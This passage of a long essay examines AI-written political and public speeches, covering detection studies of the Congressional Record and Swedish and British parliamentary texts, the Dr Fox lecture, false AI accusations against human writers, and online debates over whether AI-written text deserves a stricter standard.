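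The three speeches differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference decided the reaction. In the experiments on personal messages, people who heard nothing about AI gave Alex full credit for a chatbot's email, so Oliver would probably have escaped criticism if he had deleted three sentences. Carelessness explains how he was caught and why the clip was funny, but not Mitton's or Ling's objections, which would also apply to a carefully checked speech. In Claessens and colleagues' studies, people thought less of someone who used AI for a personal task even when that person was honest about it. If Oliver had announced the AI's role at the start, he would have avoided the accusation of concealment, but probably not the accusation that he was letting a program do his job.

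A disclosed speech on an ordinary subject would be a useful comparison, and an MP gave something close to one in the Canadian House of Commons on June 2, 2026, a week before Oliver spoke. The MP said that they had been listening to the Conservatives' arguments for a motion, had photographed its text and had asked an AI what it thought. "This is literally the response," the MP told the House (openparliament.ca, 2026). Because the MP named the source in advance, nobody could mistake the AI's words for the MP's own. But asking a chatbot for its opinion of a motion delegates more of the thinking than asking it to smooth out a list of points. If Ling is right about what people dislike, the MP's speech should bother them more than Oliver's did, even though the MP disclosed the use of AI.

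### Counting a phrase

Mitton said she had noticed many other speeches in New Brunswick that sounded like AI, but most people do little better than guessing when they judge whether a machine wrote a text. Counting suspect phrases might seem more objective. In September 2025 the British Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat told the House of Commons that members were relying on ChatGPT, and cited as a sign the phrase "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism. Searches of Hansard, the official record of debates, showed that the phrase became much more common that year.

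The suspicion had some basis. Two of the small models in Koniaris and colleagues' experiment opened British parliamentary speeches with "Mr Speaker, I rise today". But a rising count of the phrase doesn't show how many speeches a chatbot wrote, and it would be wrong to accuse any particular MP because of it. Members used the phrase before ChatGPT existed. The general election of July 2024 brought in 335 new members, more than half the House, and newcomers learn how to begin a speech partly by copying one another. The election also interrupted that year's sittings, so the 2024 total is a poor baseline unless it is adjusted for the number of speeches. Once a phrase becomes a joke, people delete it, so the count could fall while chatbot use kept rising.

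### What went into the Congressional Record

For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the blogger Nicholas Decker ran the full text of the Congressional Record and every bill proposed since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classed 25% of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months as AI-generated.

The share is much lower for speeches that members deliver on the floor. The Record also has a section called Extensions of Remarks, where members can submit text that they never deliver, mostly congratulations, tributes, editorials and commentary. When Decker separated the two, about 26% of the extensions were largely AI-written, compared with about 3% of the floor speeches. Including floor speeches with a smaller amount of AI text would almost double their share, whereas the ceremonial remarks were mostly written either entirely by AI or entirely by humans.

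The low figure is the relevant one for what legislators read aloud. The high figure matters because congressional offices seem to use AI most for messages like a tribute to a retiring fire chief, and people in the experiments thought less of that kind of message when they learned that AI had written it. Offices perhaps use AI for these tributes because there are a lot of them and hardly anyone in Congress reads them, though the people they honor do.

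Decker found that the AI texts were wordier, preferred "we" to "I" and referred less often to particular bills and other specifics. When Decker used Claude to score the texts' ideology, the AI texts scored as more socially progressive within both parties, by about 30% of the distance between the parties. The difference was smaller in bills and seemed to come from symbolic resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Decker suspects that the ideological difference reflects the programs' style and members' choices about which texts to hand over to them, and found no sign that AI had changed policy or led members to propose more bills.

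The percentages are uncertain. Pangram very rarely flags human writing in independent tests, but nobody has published such a test on congressional tributes, which follow templates. Decker's texts also begin in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they include no earlier period in which every flag would have been a mistake. The company behind Pangram provided much of the detection for free. Decker has also withdrawn the finding that staff carried the habit of using AI from office to office, after discovering an error in the statistical analysis, though the article's introduction still repeats it. The rise is probably real, because someone would have noticed by now if the detector wrongly flagged a quarter of ceremonial prose, but the exact figures could easily change before Decker turns the work into a paper.

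### Motions in Sweden and written statements in Britain

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Edinburgh Napier University, built their own detector and checked it on older texts. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* studied motions from the Swedish parliament, which are written proposals from one or more members, with reasons, and written statements from the British parliament, which are announcements that ministers publish without reading them out. The researchers deliberately avoided speeches because transcripts contain traces of spontaneous talk that are hard to get a language model to imitate.

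The researchers picked 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to mid-2021, before chatbots were in general use. A Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, summarized each text and then, in a fresh session, wrote a new one from the summary alone. The researchers thought a politician would work in much the same way, starting from a few key points. For the British texts, they also used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and took half the machine-written examples from each model. The human and machine texts covered the same subjects, so the detector couldn't rely on differences in topic to tell them apart.

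They split the texts into paragraphs and trained a simple classifier on 80% of them. It keeps a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. If a word occurs *m* times in the machine texts and *h* times in the human ones, its starting weight is

(*m* − *h*) ÷ (*m* + *h*)

A word that occurs 30 times in the machine texts and 10 times in the human ones therefore starts at 0.5, and one that only people used starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights wherever the classifier makes mistakes. To judge a new text, the classifier adds up the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, and labels the text as machine-written if the total is zero or more. Anyone can inspect the weights and see which words produced a verdict, which isn't possible with Pangram. The verdict usually depends on many words, which is another reason not to rely on a single phrase like "I rise to speak".

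The classifier correctly labeled 95% of the English paragraphs and 97% of the Swedish paragraphs that it hadn't seen in training, but it wrongly flagged 6% and 4% of the human-written ones, respectively, as AI-written. Those error rates would be far too high for finding a few machine-written texts among thousands. Whole texts are easier to classify because they contain more evidence. When the researchers ran the classifier on complete British statements from 2021 and Swedish motions from the 2021–22 session, almost all of which a person must have written, it wrongly flagged only one in each country.

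They then applied it to later texts, up to April 2026. They also tried a more sensitive test, which flagged a text if at least one paragraph looked clearly machine-written.

| British year | Whole statement flagged | At least one paragraph | Swedish session | Whole motion flagged | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
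| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The strongest evidence here is the rise in the share of Swedish motions flagged as AI-written, from 0.1% in 2022–23 to 6.5% in 2025–26. The data cover more than 13,500 motions, and the rate grew every session. A change in who was writing the motions is unlikely to explain the rise, because Sweden elected a new parliament in September 2022 and the rate was still close to zero in that parliament's first session. A flagged motion need not be entirely machine-written, since heavy editing by a chatbot could also cause it to be flagged.

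The British result is much less reliable. The published percentages and the total of 4,209 statements imply that the 2.1% for early 2026 represents between five and nine statements. That is more than we would expect from the classifier's earlier error rate, but a few ministers or officials who like using chatbots could account for all of it. In the years before 2026, the whole-text figures come to one or two statements a year, no more than the classifier might flag by mistake.

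The paragraph figures for Britain look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. They had already risen from 2.4% to 3.5% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so most of that increase must have had another cause, whether chance or a gradual change in how the government writes. The same cause could explain part of the later rise. A stricter cutoff removed nearly all the false alarms for 2021, but the table's yearly percentages use the looser one.

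Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and read every text that contained one. None disclosed that AI had helped to write it, though a member could have mentioned this elsewhere, for instance in a debate.

### Rules on disclosure

The researchers call this silence an egregious violation of existing guidelines, though they acknowledge that the guidelines aren't binding. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of parliaments, advises parliaments to label documents written with AI and name the program and version, and advises members to be clear about when and how they use AI. A British government framework recommends that government employees signpost AI-generated content. Ministers' written statements usually begin as civil servants' drafts, so this recommendation fits the British texts better than advice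 to MPs does.

By August 2026, the main published rules in the US Congress covered which AI tools offices could use and for what. The House adopted a general AI policy in September 2024 that set out permitted and prohibited uses. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks the use of AI in Congress, commented on Decker's article that the list of approved tools varies considerably across the House and Senate. The reader added that, according to congressional staff, the House's version of Microsoft's Copilot occasionally blocks text that it classes as political. Staff whose text is blocked may turn to another program. A member whose office uses an approved tool doesn't have to disclose that it wrote a speech just because the tool was approved.

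New Brunswick may get a chance to write its own rule. On the afternoon of Oliver's speech, the government's house leader proposed a committee to modernize the legislature's rules, citing "technological realities" among the reasons. The motion didn't mention AI. It named 11 members to the committee, including Oliver, and called for recommendations by May 28, 2027. Members refused to take up the motion without notice, so it had to wait until at least June 12.

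## When a human speech sounds like a machine's

People sometimes say that a chatbot could have written a speech when a person actually wrote it. They may mean that the speech has no substance. Audiences approved of such speeches long before chatbots existed, and the best-known case is a lecture from 1970.

### The Dr Fox lecture

Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to people who taught in the health professions. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, who would speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The actor knew nothing about the subject. The researchers had filled a popular article on game theory with ambiguities, invented terms, faulty reasoning and contradictions, according to Strømsø's *Forførende entusiasme* (2016; roughly, "Seductive enthusiasm"), a Norwegian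 review of 40 years of research on the lecture. Open Culture's *The Dr. Fox Lecture* (2011) reports that the actor had a day to learn the script. He spoke for an hour, with lively gestures and irrelevant jokes, and then took questions for half an hour. Significance magazine reports that the audience asked many questions and was satisfied with the replies.

Eleven people attended that first talk. According to an online discussion, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, the researchers later showed a film of it to 11 mental health educators and to 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course. Knight (1977) reports in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that favourable answers on the questionnaire outnumbered unfavourable ones in all three groups. The education writer David Walker says that over 90% of the audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking. Armstrong (1980) states that none of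 the 55 people realized the lecture was nonsense.

However, the questionnaire made approval easy. It asked whether Fox seemed interested in his subject, gave enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way. A participant in the online discussion objected that a nonsensical talk could get a yes to most of these questions, and Fox did seem interested. Walker points out that nobody asked the audience whether they had understood the lecture. The researchers also had no comparison group that heard the same actor give a talk with real content.

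Ware and Williams later filled that gap with *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. They covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and stories, digressions and promises of what was to come took up the rest of the time. The actor gave each version once with warmth, humour and enthusiasm and once without. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. Nobody introduced the lecturer this time, so a false reputation couldn't raise the ratings.

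| Points covered | Rating, lively delivery | Rating, flat delivery | Test score, lively | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Removing most of the content from the lively lecture made no significant difference to its ratings, although the students' test scores fell. When the delivery was flat, the fullest lecture got clearly better ratings than the other two. The lively lecture with four points got slightly higher ratings than the flat one with 26, though that difference could be due to chance.

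Students also did better on the test after a lively lecture. They may have learned more, or the lecture may have motivated them to try harder. A later experiment that Strømsø describes supports the second explanation, because delivery no longer affected test scores when students were paid for correct answers.

Paying students also seems to have made them better judges. In 1982 Ware and Herbert Marsh reanalysed the data and split the overall rating into five parts. Among students who had known about the money before the lecture, only the content mattered. Among the rest, who had no such reason to concentrate, the lively delivery raised both ratings and test scores.

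The main revision came from Peer and Babad's *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). They showed the original film to several new groups of students, who rated it as favourably as the 1970s audiences had. Peer and Babad also asked the students whether they had learned anything, which Naftulin and colleagues had not asked, and most said no. Those who already knew some game theory found the content meaningless and the speaker entertaining. Strømsø notes that about 30% of the students did think they had learned something, so the talk misled a sizeable minority.

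The audiences were therefore probably less gullible than the popular version of the story implies. Many of them enjoyed a performance and said so on a form that covered little else. But their approval was not evidence that the talk had any content. Applause for the teacher's library talk is not evidence of its content either, whoever wrote it.

### Babbling and skimming

In *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) uses "babbling" for talk that sounds as if it rests on more understanding than it does. He treats the ability to write as knowledge of which words go together. Some of that knowledge is simple, such as which word tends to follow the previous one or two. A program can learn these patterns, which Hanson calls low-order correlations, by counting which words follow which in a large collection of texts. Kassarnig's program for writing congressional speeches relied heavily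 on them, choosing each word based on the previous five. Other patterns depend on understanding how the parts of a subject relate, and counting doesn't reveal them.

Hanson calls speech that relies mostly on simple patterns "babbling". His main evidence comes from 18 years of grading. The typical student learns which terms belong together and which combinations sound good, but most students get an exam question wrong when those associations suggest the wrong answer. Hanson thinks polite conversation, inspirational TED talks and much punditry work the same way. He says babbling can comfort or entertain people, and he doesn't call it meaningless, but he thinks it is a poor source of insight.

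The exam question is a good test because knowing the vocabulary isn't enough to answer it. Hanson has no such test for TED speakers. A physicist who explains quantum mechanics in familiar phrases may understand it very well but be speaking to people who don't, so simple talk alone doesn't show that the speaker is babbling.

*Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Sarah Constantin, 2019) applied Hanson's idea to readers of the GPT-2 samples that OpenAI published in February 2019. Constantin found that all the samples looked normal when skimmed, including an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, and that the absurdities appeared only on careful reading. In one sample, scientists named some unicorns "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, and in the next sentence the animals had four horns. The Kennedy sample gave the volume of a human brain as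 about one and a half cubic centimetres.

Constantin noticed more problems when a sample's subject interested her. She found one about Spanish history obviously absurd, but one about video games, which didn't interest her, seemed unobjectionable. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers "on autopilot".

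When people don't understand a passage, they often assume that it makes sense and that the fault is theirs. Constantin recommends that they instead treat the passage as if they had never read it, a habit she calls "default to null". Listeners need this habit more than readers do because they can't go back over a sentence. Fox's lecture had almost no content, so anyone there who had applied the habit would have taken almost nothing away from it.

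OpenAI had selected the samples, and Constantin's account is one reader's experience, not an experiment. But it fits the finding that students who expected to be paid for correct answers focused on a lecture's content.

### Does it follow that the text is empty?

The two essays suggest a way to judge human writing as well. They argue that if a program that tracks only surface patterns can produce a text, the text shows little thought. This was a reasonable suspicion about formulaic speeches when the programs were weak. If a system that didn't understand economics could have written a minister's speech on the economy, the speech gave listeners no reason to think that the minister understood economics.

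Even then, the argument worked only if the program's text was as good as the human speech. Constantin's samples matched human writing when she skimmed them, but not when she concentrated. That showed how little attention skimming involves, but it didn't show that real acceptance speeches are empty. To show that, someone would have needed a GPT-2 speech that seemed as good as a real one when read carefully.

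People also tend to overestimate what a genuine match would prove. If a thoughtless program and a thoughtful person could both have written a paragraph, the paragraph isn't evidence of either thought or thoughtlessness. A very simple program could produce "I'm sorry for your loss", even though most people who say it mean it.

The larger problem is that the argument depends on the program being weak. In 2019, Constantin thought machine learning generally couldn't do explicit reasoning. Language models now help prove major theorems, and a proof has to be correct at every step, however well it reads. A machine could have written such a proof, and nobody would call it empty. So we can no longer judge whether a speech has content by asking whether a machine could have written it.

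A chatbot that can help with a proof may still write a speech full of stock phrases when a teacher types two sentences about a library, because stock phrases are an adequate answer to that request.

A narrower criticism is still useful, namely that an outsider could have guessed everything in the speech from the occasion, the speaker and the position. Anyone who knows that a retired teacher opposes closing the library can predict some praise for reading and a mention of children, but not that the chess club would lose its only free room. If a speech has no such details, a chatbot with an ordinary prompt could probably have written an equivalent one, and the listener has learned little beyond which side the speaker is on.

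### Empty, impersonal or effortless

People who say a machine could have written a speech may mean that it has no content, that nothing in it is particular to the speaker, or that nobody put effort into it. One of these complaints can be true of a speech even if the others are not.

Listeners who don't know who wrote a speech can still check what it claims, whether the claims are true and whether they support the conclusion. Ware and Williams did something similar when they counted the points in each lecture. The Dr Fox lecture fails this test even though people wrote it. They took a meaningful article and carefully removed the sense from it.

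Listeners need to know something about a speaker to judge whether a speech is particular to that person. They can imagine somebody else giving it and see whether anything would have to change. Bill Oliver's warning about advocacy offices has content but fails this test. How much this matters depends on the occasion. An argument about the cost of heating a library is as good from a neighbour as from the teacher, but a eulogy that would suit anybody's father is poor even if every sentence is true.

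Effort is the hardest of the three to judge, because it is hard to tell from a finished text how much work went into it. A paragraph that sounds effortless may have taken a day to write. To find out, listeners would have to ask the speaker how the speech was written or see earlier drafts. Whether effort should matter to them depends on the speech. British studies of outsourced vows suggest that wedding guests may care about it a great deal, but the time spent on an argument doesn't determine whether it is correct.

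A listener who notices a stock phrase can easily decide that a chatbot wrote the speech, conclude that the speaker made no effort, and stop considering whether the argument is right. Each of these steps could be mistaken, and if a person wrote the speech, the listener has wrongly accused them of using a chatbot.

### Accusations in book reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined how often readers, unprompted, accuse a book of being written by AI. It used 863 one- to three-star reviews collected from Amazon's pages for 78 bestselling books in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the threshold. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, and the next highest of the eight categories was gardening, at 5.7%.

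The sample favoured harsh reviews that other customers had marked as helpful, so these figures describe the most prominent criticism and don't show how many readers are suspicious. The study also couldn't establish which accusations were true, though some had good evidence. In one case, the author didn't seem to exist.

Two of the accusations were certainly false, because the books came out before ChatGPT did. In 2024 a reviewer wrote that most of a 2018 book was "either AI generated" or something else as bad, and in 2025 another said that a 2019 book read as though someone had copied it from ChatGPT. These reviewers were using AI as a name for writing they found poor, whether or not they believed the accusation.

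The other reviews suggest this happens more widely. Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more about shallow content than other dissatisfied reviewers did. Of the 36 accusations that could be classified by their main evidence, seven had no evidence, seven relied on shallow content and eight on the prose style. Only seven relied mainly on a doubtful author or on visible traces of AI, such as generated pictures.

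Readers also explained a book's faults differently depending on its subject. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may contain more machine-written text. But their readers are also already thinking about AI, so a human author who writes about the subject badly, or just simply, may be more likely to be accused of using it.

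Formulaic writing seems to carry a similar risk. All six accusations in the computer security category concerned certification exam guides, which have to follow the published list of exam topics. Speeches of welcome and thanks also have to follow a pattern.

No way of writing is obviously safe from suspicion, either. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study took faultless grammar as one. One reviewer suggested that a badly written guide might be the result of AI, poor editing, or an author whose first language wasn't English. Readers could therefore accuse a non-native English speaker of using AI because of mistakes that a chatbot would have corrected.

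The accusations had no visible effect on the books' positions on the bestseller lists. The median rank was 5.5 for books with at least one accusation and 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But every book in the sample was a bestseller, so the comparison leaves out any that suspicion had kept off the lists.

### The speechwriter with 24 and 28 "tells"

A professional speechwriter can have more to lose from an accusation of using AI than a bestselling author. Pro Rhetoric's *In a Veteran Speechwriter's Hard-Wrought Work, Claude Finds Dozens of AI 'Tells'* describes a speechwriter who checked two of her own recent speeches with a prompt for finding AI writing. Brent Kerrigan, an AI specialist at the Professional Speechwriters Association, had sent the prompt to colleagues so they could check material that other people gave them. The speechwriter ran it on the version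 of Claude that her employer permits. She says that she doesn't use AI to write speeches, isn't allowed to and doesn't want to.

Claude listed 24 alleged signs of AI in one speech and 28 in the other. They included the rule of three, the old habit of grouping words or ideas in threes. The person who delivers her speeches loves this device. Claude also objected that almost every sentence was grammatically complete and that the speaker never seemed to "catch himself". This is a strange objection to a prepared speech, because people prepare speeches partly to avoid having to correct themselves.

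For one of the speeches, Claude judged that a person had built the argument and chosen the data, and that AI had helped with the transitions, the structure and an extended metaphor. It said the metaphor's parts matched their subject "too neatly". The speechwriter replied that she had worked extremely hard on that metaphor. Claude had taken the neatness her work produced as a sign of AI help.

The counts mean very little. Pro Rhetoric doesn't say how many signs the same prompt finds in a speech a chatbot wrote, or in one from 1995, so 24 could be high, low or typical. The prompt also told Claude what to look for, and a search for suspicious features will usually find some. Desai and colleagues found that leading chatbots can do much better when simply asked who wrote a text.

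Kerrigan replied to the speechwriter that language models learned from speeches she and her colleagues had written. This explains why human and AI speeches overlap, and why the rule of three is poor evidence that an AI wrote a speech. A feature suggests AI authorship only if chatbots use it more often than people do in the same kind of text, and speechwriters have used groups of three since antiquity.

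She called the experience infuriating and "anxiety producing", although she had run the test herself and nobody had accused her. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reports for NPR that editors are screening submissions with imperfect detectors, and that other writers who say they were falsely accused don't know what triggered the result. Some worry they will lose work or their reputation before they can prove the software was wrong.

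### How writers may respond

Writers can try to avoid suspicion by changing their style. In 2017 Hanson predicted that as machines got better at babbling, people would try to distinguish themselves from them. He hoped people would make deeper sense, but thought they might instead develop very distinctive personal styles or use ironic, allusive talk that only insiders can follow.

*When Clarity Starts to Sound Like AI, Democracy Is in Trouble*, an essay published by the Stanford Humanities Center, describes how the detector GPTZero labelled a piece of the writer's own work AI-generated. Its reasons included a "straightforward and simple structure" and a logical progression from one sentence to the next. GPTZero then offered to "humanize" the text. The new version was chattier and in places vaguer, and the writer thought it "sounded nothing like me", but GPTZero rated it 100% human.

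GPTZero rarely flags human writing in independent tests, so this was probably an unlucky result. The writer worries more about readers, though, and says that when a student's work sounds careful and composed, the rest of the class now pauses and exchanges glances. Some writers respond by making their prose rougher, more emotional or more eccentric.

The essay argues that this favours insiders. Humour and a distinctive voice work best with people who share the writer's background, while plain, clear prose lets strangers examine an argument without having to like or trust the writer. If clear prose attracts suspicion and writers need a personal voice to dispel it, people without connections will find it harder to be heard.

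The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly one teacher's observations, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that many readers outside a university aren't looking for AI at all. Where people are looking, speakers the audience doesn't know would find it harder to answer suspicion. If the retired teacher had written a clear, orderly talk without help, former pupils in the audience could say the teacher had always talked like that. Someone who had moved to the town a month earlier might have nobody to vouch for the same talk.

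## Whether a stricter standard for AI-written speeches is justified

A false accusation of using AI is plainly unfair to the speaker. It is harder to say whether listeners who know that a chatbot wrote a speech should think less of it than they would if a person had written the same words.

Users of the EA Forum and LessWrong argued in 2025 and 2026 about whether AI-written posts should be held to a stricter standard. The EA Forum is a discussion website for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and LessWrong is a related site about reasoning and AI. Most of the users' points also apply to speeches.

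### The case against marking a text down

An EA Forum contributor who had used AI to help structure, draft and revise a post complained that the most popular comments were about the AI rather than the argument. The contributor had a full-time job and said that the post would not have been written without AI. Readers who suspected AI use, the contributor added, seemed to demand more rigour than they did from similar posts by people.

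After criticism, the contributor accepted that readers can't read everything and may reasonably skip text that sounds like AI if such text is usually poor. But the contributor argued that readers no longer need this shortcut once they have read and assessed a text, and called it "pure prejudice" to treat the same faults as minor in a human's post and serious in an AI's. The contributor compared such readers to a judge who accepts weaker proof of guilt because of crime statistics about people like the defendant. A critic replied that dismissing a decent post does far less harm than convicting an innocent person. That is true, though a speaker whose neighbours dismiss a decent talk loses more than an anonymous writer does.

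The contributor's position resembles an older principle. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they give no reasons, a listener should believe the geologist more readily. But once each has presented a full technical case, and the cases are equally good and the references check out, the geologist's reputation adds very little. It mattered mainly as a sign that good arguments existed, and the listener has now seen the arguments.

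Yudkowsky explains the logic with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, a fully known argument screens off the expert who believes it:

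P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

Suppose the retired teacher argues that closing the library would save little on fuel because the library's boiler also heats the school next door. Anyone who inspects the pipes and the fuel bills can judge this argument without knowing who or what came up with it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges some limits to the principle. The listener must be able to follow the argument, and an expert is more likely to know of evidence against it. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments they present are often a small part of why they hold their own views. A three-minute talk without references fits this description. A later commenter added that listeners often think they have understood a technical argument when they haven't. The principle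 therefore applies only to the parts of a speech that listeners have properly assessed.

One of the contributor's critics on the EA Forum made a similar point with two comparisons. An essay in Comic Sans may look unpromising because the font is popular with unserious people, but the font is no help in judging the essay once the reader has finished it. A paper by a researcher known for faking data deserves suspicion even after a careful reading, because reading can't reveal whether anyone took the measurements. AI authorship could be like either, depending on how much the listener had to take on trust.

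### What listeners have to take on trust

If a teacher says in a speech that a former pupil learned English at the library's back table, listeners have only the teacher's word for it. In the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the LessWrong user TsviBT argues that text from a large language model (LLM) can't stand in for a person's word. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it. Others can ask them what they meant and how they know, and can remember later whether they were right. TsviBT thinks that someone who publishes an LLM's text as their own offers none of this. The objection would hold even if LLMs had minds, because the text still wouldn't be the publisher's own testimony.

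A commenter illustrated the point with two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and the other is a collection of veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses in Vietnam. If a language model turned out to have produced both, the accounts would be worthless, while the number would still be as valuable as before.

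Many speeches contain both kinds of material. In the teacher's speech, the boiler argument is like the number, and the story about the pupil is like the veterans' accounts. The story loses its value only if the chatbot made it up. The same commenter looked at a LessWrong post that Claude had helped to write and found two of its personal statements word for word in the author's draft, so they were honest. If the teacher tells a chatbot about a real pupil and it improves the sentences, the town still has the teacher's word that the pupil existed.

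An AI rewrite can more easily change how confident a speaker sounds. In March 2026, LessWrong announced rules, based partly on an essay by TsviBT, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put AI-written text in labelled blocks, including text that a person wrote and an AI then substantially revised. Light editing is exempt, as are facts and arguments that an author found with AI help and put in their own words. The announcement includes a hypothetical author who, when asked why they are so confident of a claim, has to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. A chatbot could easily turn the teacher's "I worry that some children will read less" into "our children will stop reading".

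One user suggested exempting authors who stand by a text as much as if they had written it. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because even many experienced users had misjudged their own posts. This is only the moderator's impression, but it suggests that a speaker who finds nothing wrong with a chatbot's draft should reread it and ask of each sentence whether they would have put it that strongly.

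The testimony objection is therefore sound for claims that listeners can't check and the speaker hasn't confirmed, but it doesn't justify rating the boiler argument lower.

### Fluent prose and missing arguments

The critic who brought up Comic Sans also suggested that AI may make a case more persuasive than its evidence deserves. If so, a speech's persuasiveness is weaker evidence that its case is sound. Suppose half of all the cases people hear are sound, and neighbours' speeches convince a listener of 80% of the sound cases and 40% of the unsound ones. A convincing case then has a 67% chance of being sound. If chatbots' better writing raises those rates to 90% and 75%, the chance falls to 55%.

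These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. In pooled studies, messages by language models and by people were about equally persuasive, although newer models have done better in conversations and debates. Skilled people can also make a weak case convincing, as the actor in the Dr Fox lecture did. Whoever wrote the speech, listeners should check more and rely less on how convinced they feel. Once they have checked the boiler, they have no reason to discount the argument again because the prose was good.

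Fluent prose has also become a worse guide to clear thinking. Before chatbots, someone with a muddled idea usually wrote a muddled text, so readers could often reject it quickly. A chatbot can express the same idea in tidy sentences, so readers have to examine the idea itself to find the problem. This is harder for a live audience, which has to keep up with the speaker. Listeners who know a chatbot wrote a speech therefore have some reason to wait before making up their minds, even if they found it convincing.

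Listeners also make assumptions about what a speech leaves out. If the teacher doesn't mention what else the town could cut, a charitable neighbour may assume that the teacher thought about this but ran out of time. The critic argued that readers often give human authors this benefit of the doubt, and that doing so is riskier with AI-assisted text because perhaps nobody thought about what was left out.

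This is the strongest objection to judging an argument without regard to its source, because it concerns something that isn't in the text. Yudkowsky makes the same allowance in his remark about experts and counterevidence. But the objection doesn't always count against a chatbot. A leading chatbot may be able to produce more counterarguments to the teacher's case than the teacher can, and may have left them out because the teacher asked for a one-sided speech. Many people also give speeches without considering the other side. Someone in the audience can check whether the teacher has considered it by asking what the teacher would cut instead. The teacher should get the benefit of the doubt only if the answer is good, no matter who wrote the speech.

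### Effort and concealment

Effort can be evidence that a speaker cares, as it is in vows and apologies, but it doesn't improve a practical argument, such as one about a boiler.

Effort also used to serve as what one LessWrong user called "proof-of-work". Writing a long post took time, so people who wasted their readers' time also wasted their own. Chatbots remove most of that effort, and a website or a legislature may need rules to stop people from flooding it with text. The teacher at the town meeting still has to give up an evening and speak in front of the neighbours, so the audience has some proof of commitment that readers of an online post don't have.

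A rule that rewards effort also favours people who have time and write easily. The EA Forum contributor worried about parents with half an hour to spare, experts who can't structure an argument and people writing in a second language. Without a chatbot, they may not speak at all.

Critics of concealment say that a speaker who hides who wrote the speech deceives the audience. This depends on what the audience expects and what the speaker has led it to believe. *On the Use of AI in Comments*, a policy of the philosophy news site Daily Nous, states that everyone there expects others to use their own words, so anyone who posts a chatbot's comment there breaks a known expectation. Most town meetings have no such rule, and the teacher's neighbours may never have thought about it.

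Deception is a reason to think less of the speaker and to trust the speaker's other unsupported claims less, but not to think that the boiler heats only the library. Marking down every disclosed use of AI also gives speakers a reason to hide it. The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their AI use, but moderators found that some people disclosed trivial help while others passed off low-effort AI posts as substantially edited. In July 2026, the site switched to scanning posts and labelling them automatically (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). Nobody can easily scan and label a speech while it is being given.

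### Ghostwriting and its critics

Many speakers have hidden the help they received from other people. In ancient Athens, Lysias wrote each client's speech in words that suited the client's character, a skill the Greeks called *ethopoeia*, or character-making. *Ghosting Authenticity* (Bruss, 2011) cites a scholar's view that these lifelike portrayals helped hide the speechwriter and made the clients' arguments seem more probable.

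According to Świątczak-Wasilewska's *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (2024), Alexander Hamilton ghostwrote George Washington's Farewell Address. The White House first hired someone mainly to write speeches in the 1920s, under Warren Harding, and opened a dedicated writing office in 1969, under Richard Nixon.

In a 1961 article, "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches", the communication scholar Ernest Bormann argued that ghostwriting speeches is a deception similar to plagiarism, because audiences form an opinion of the speaker from words that don't represent the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement".

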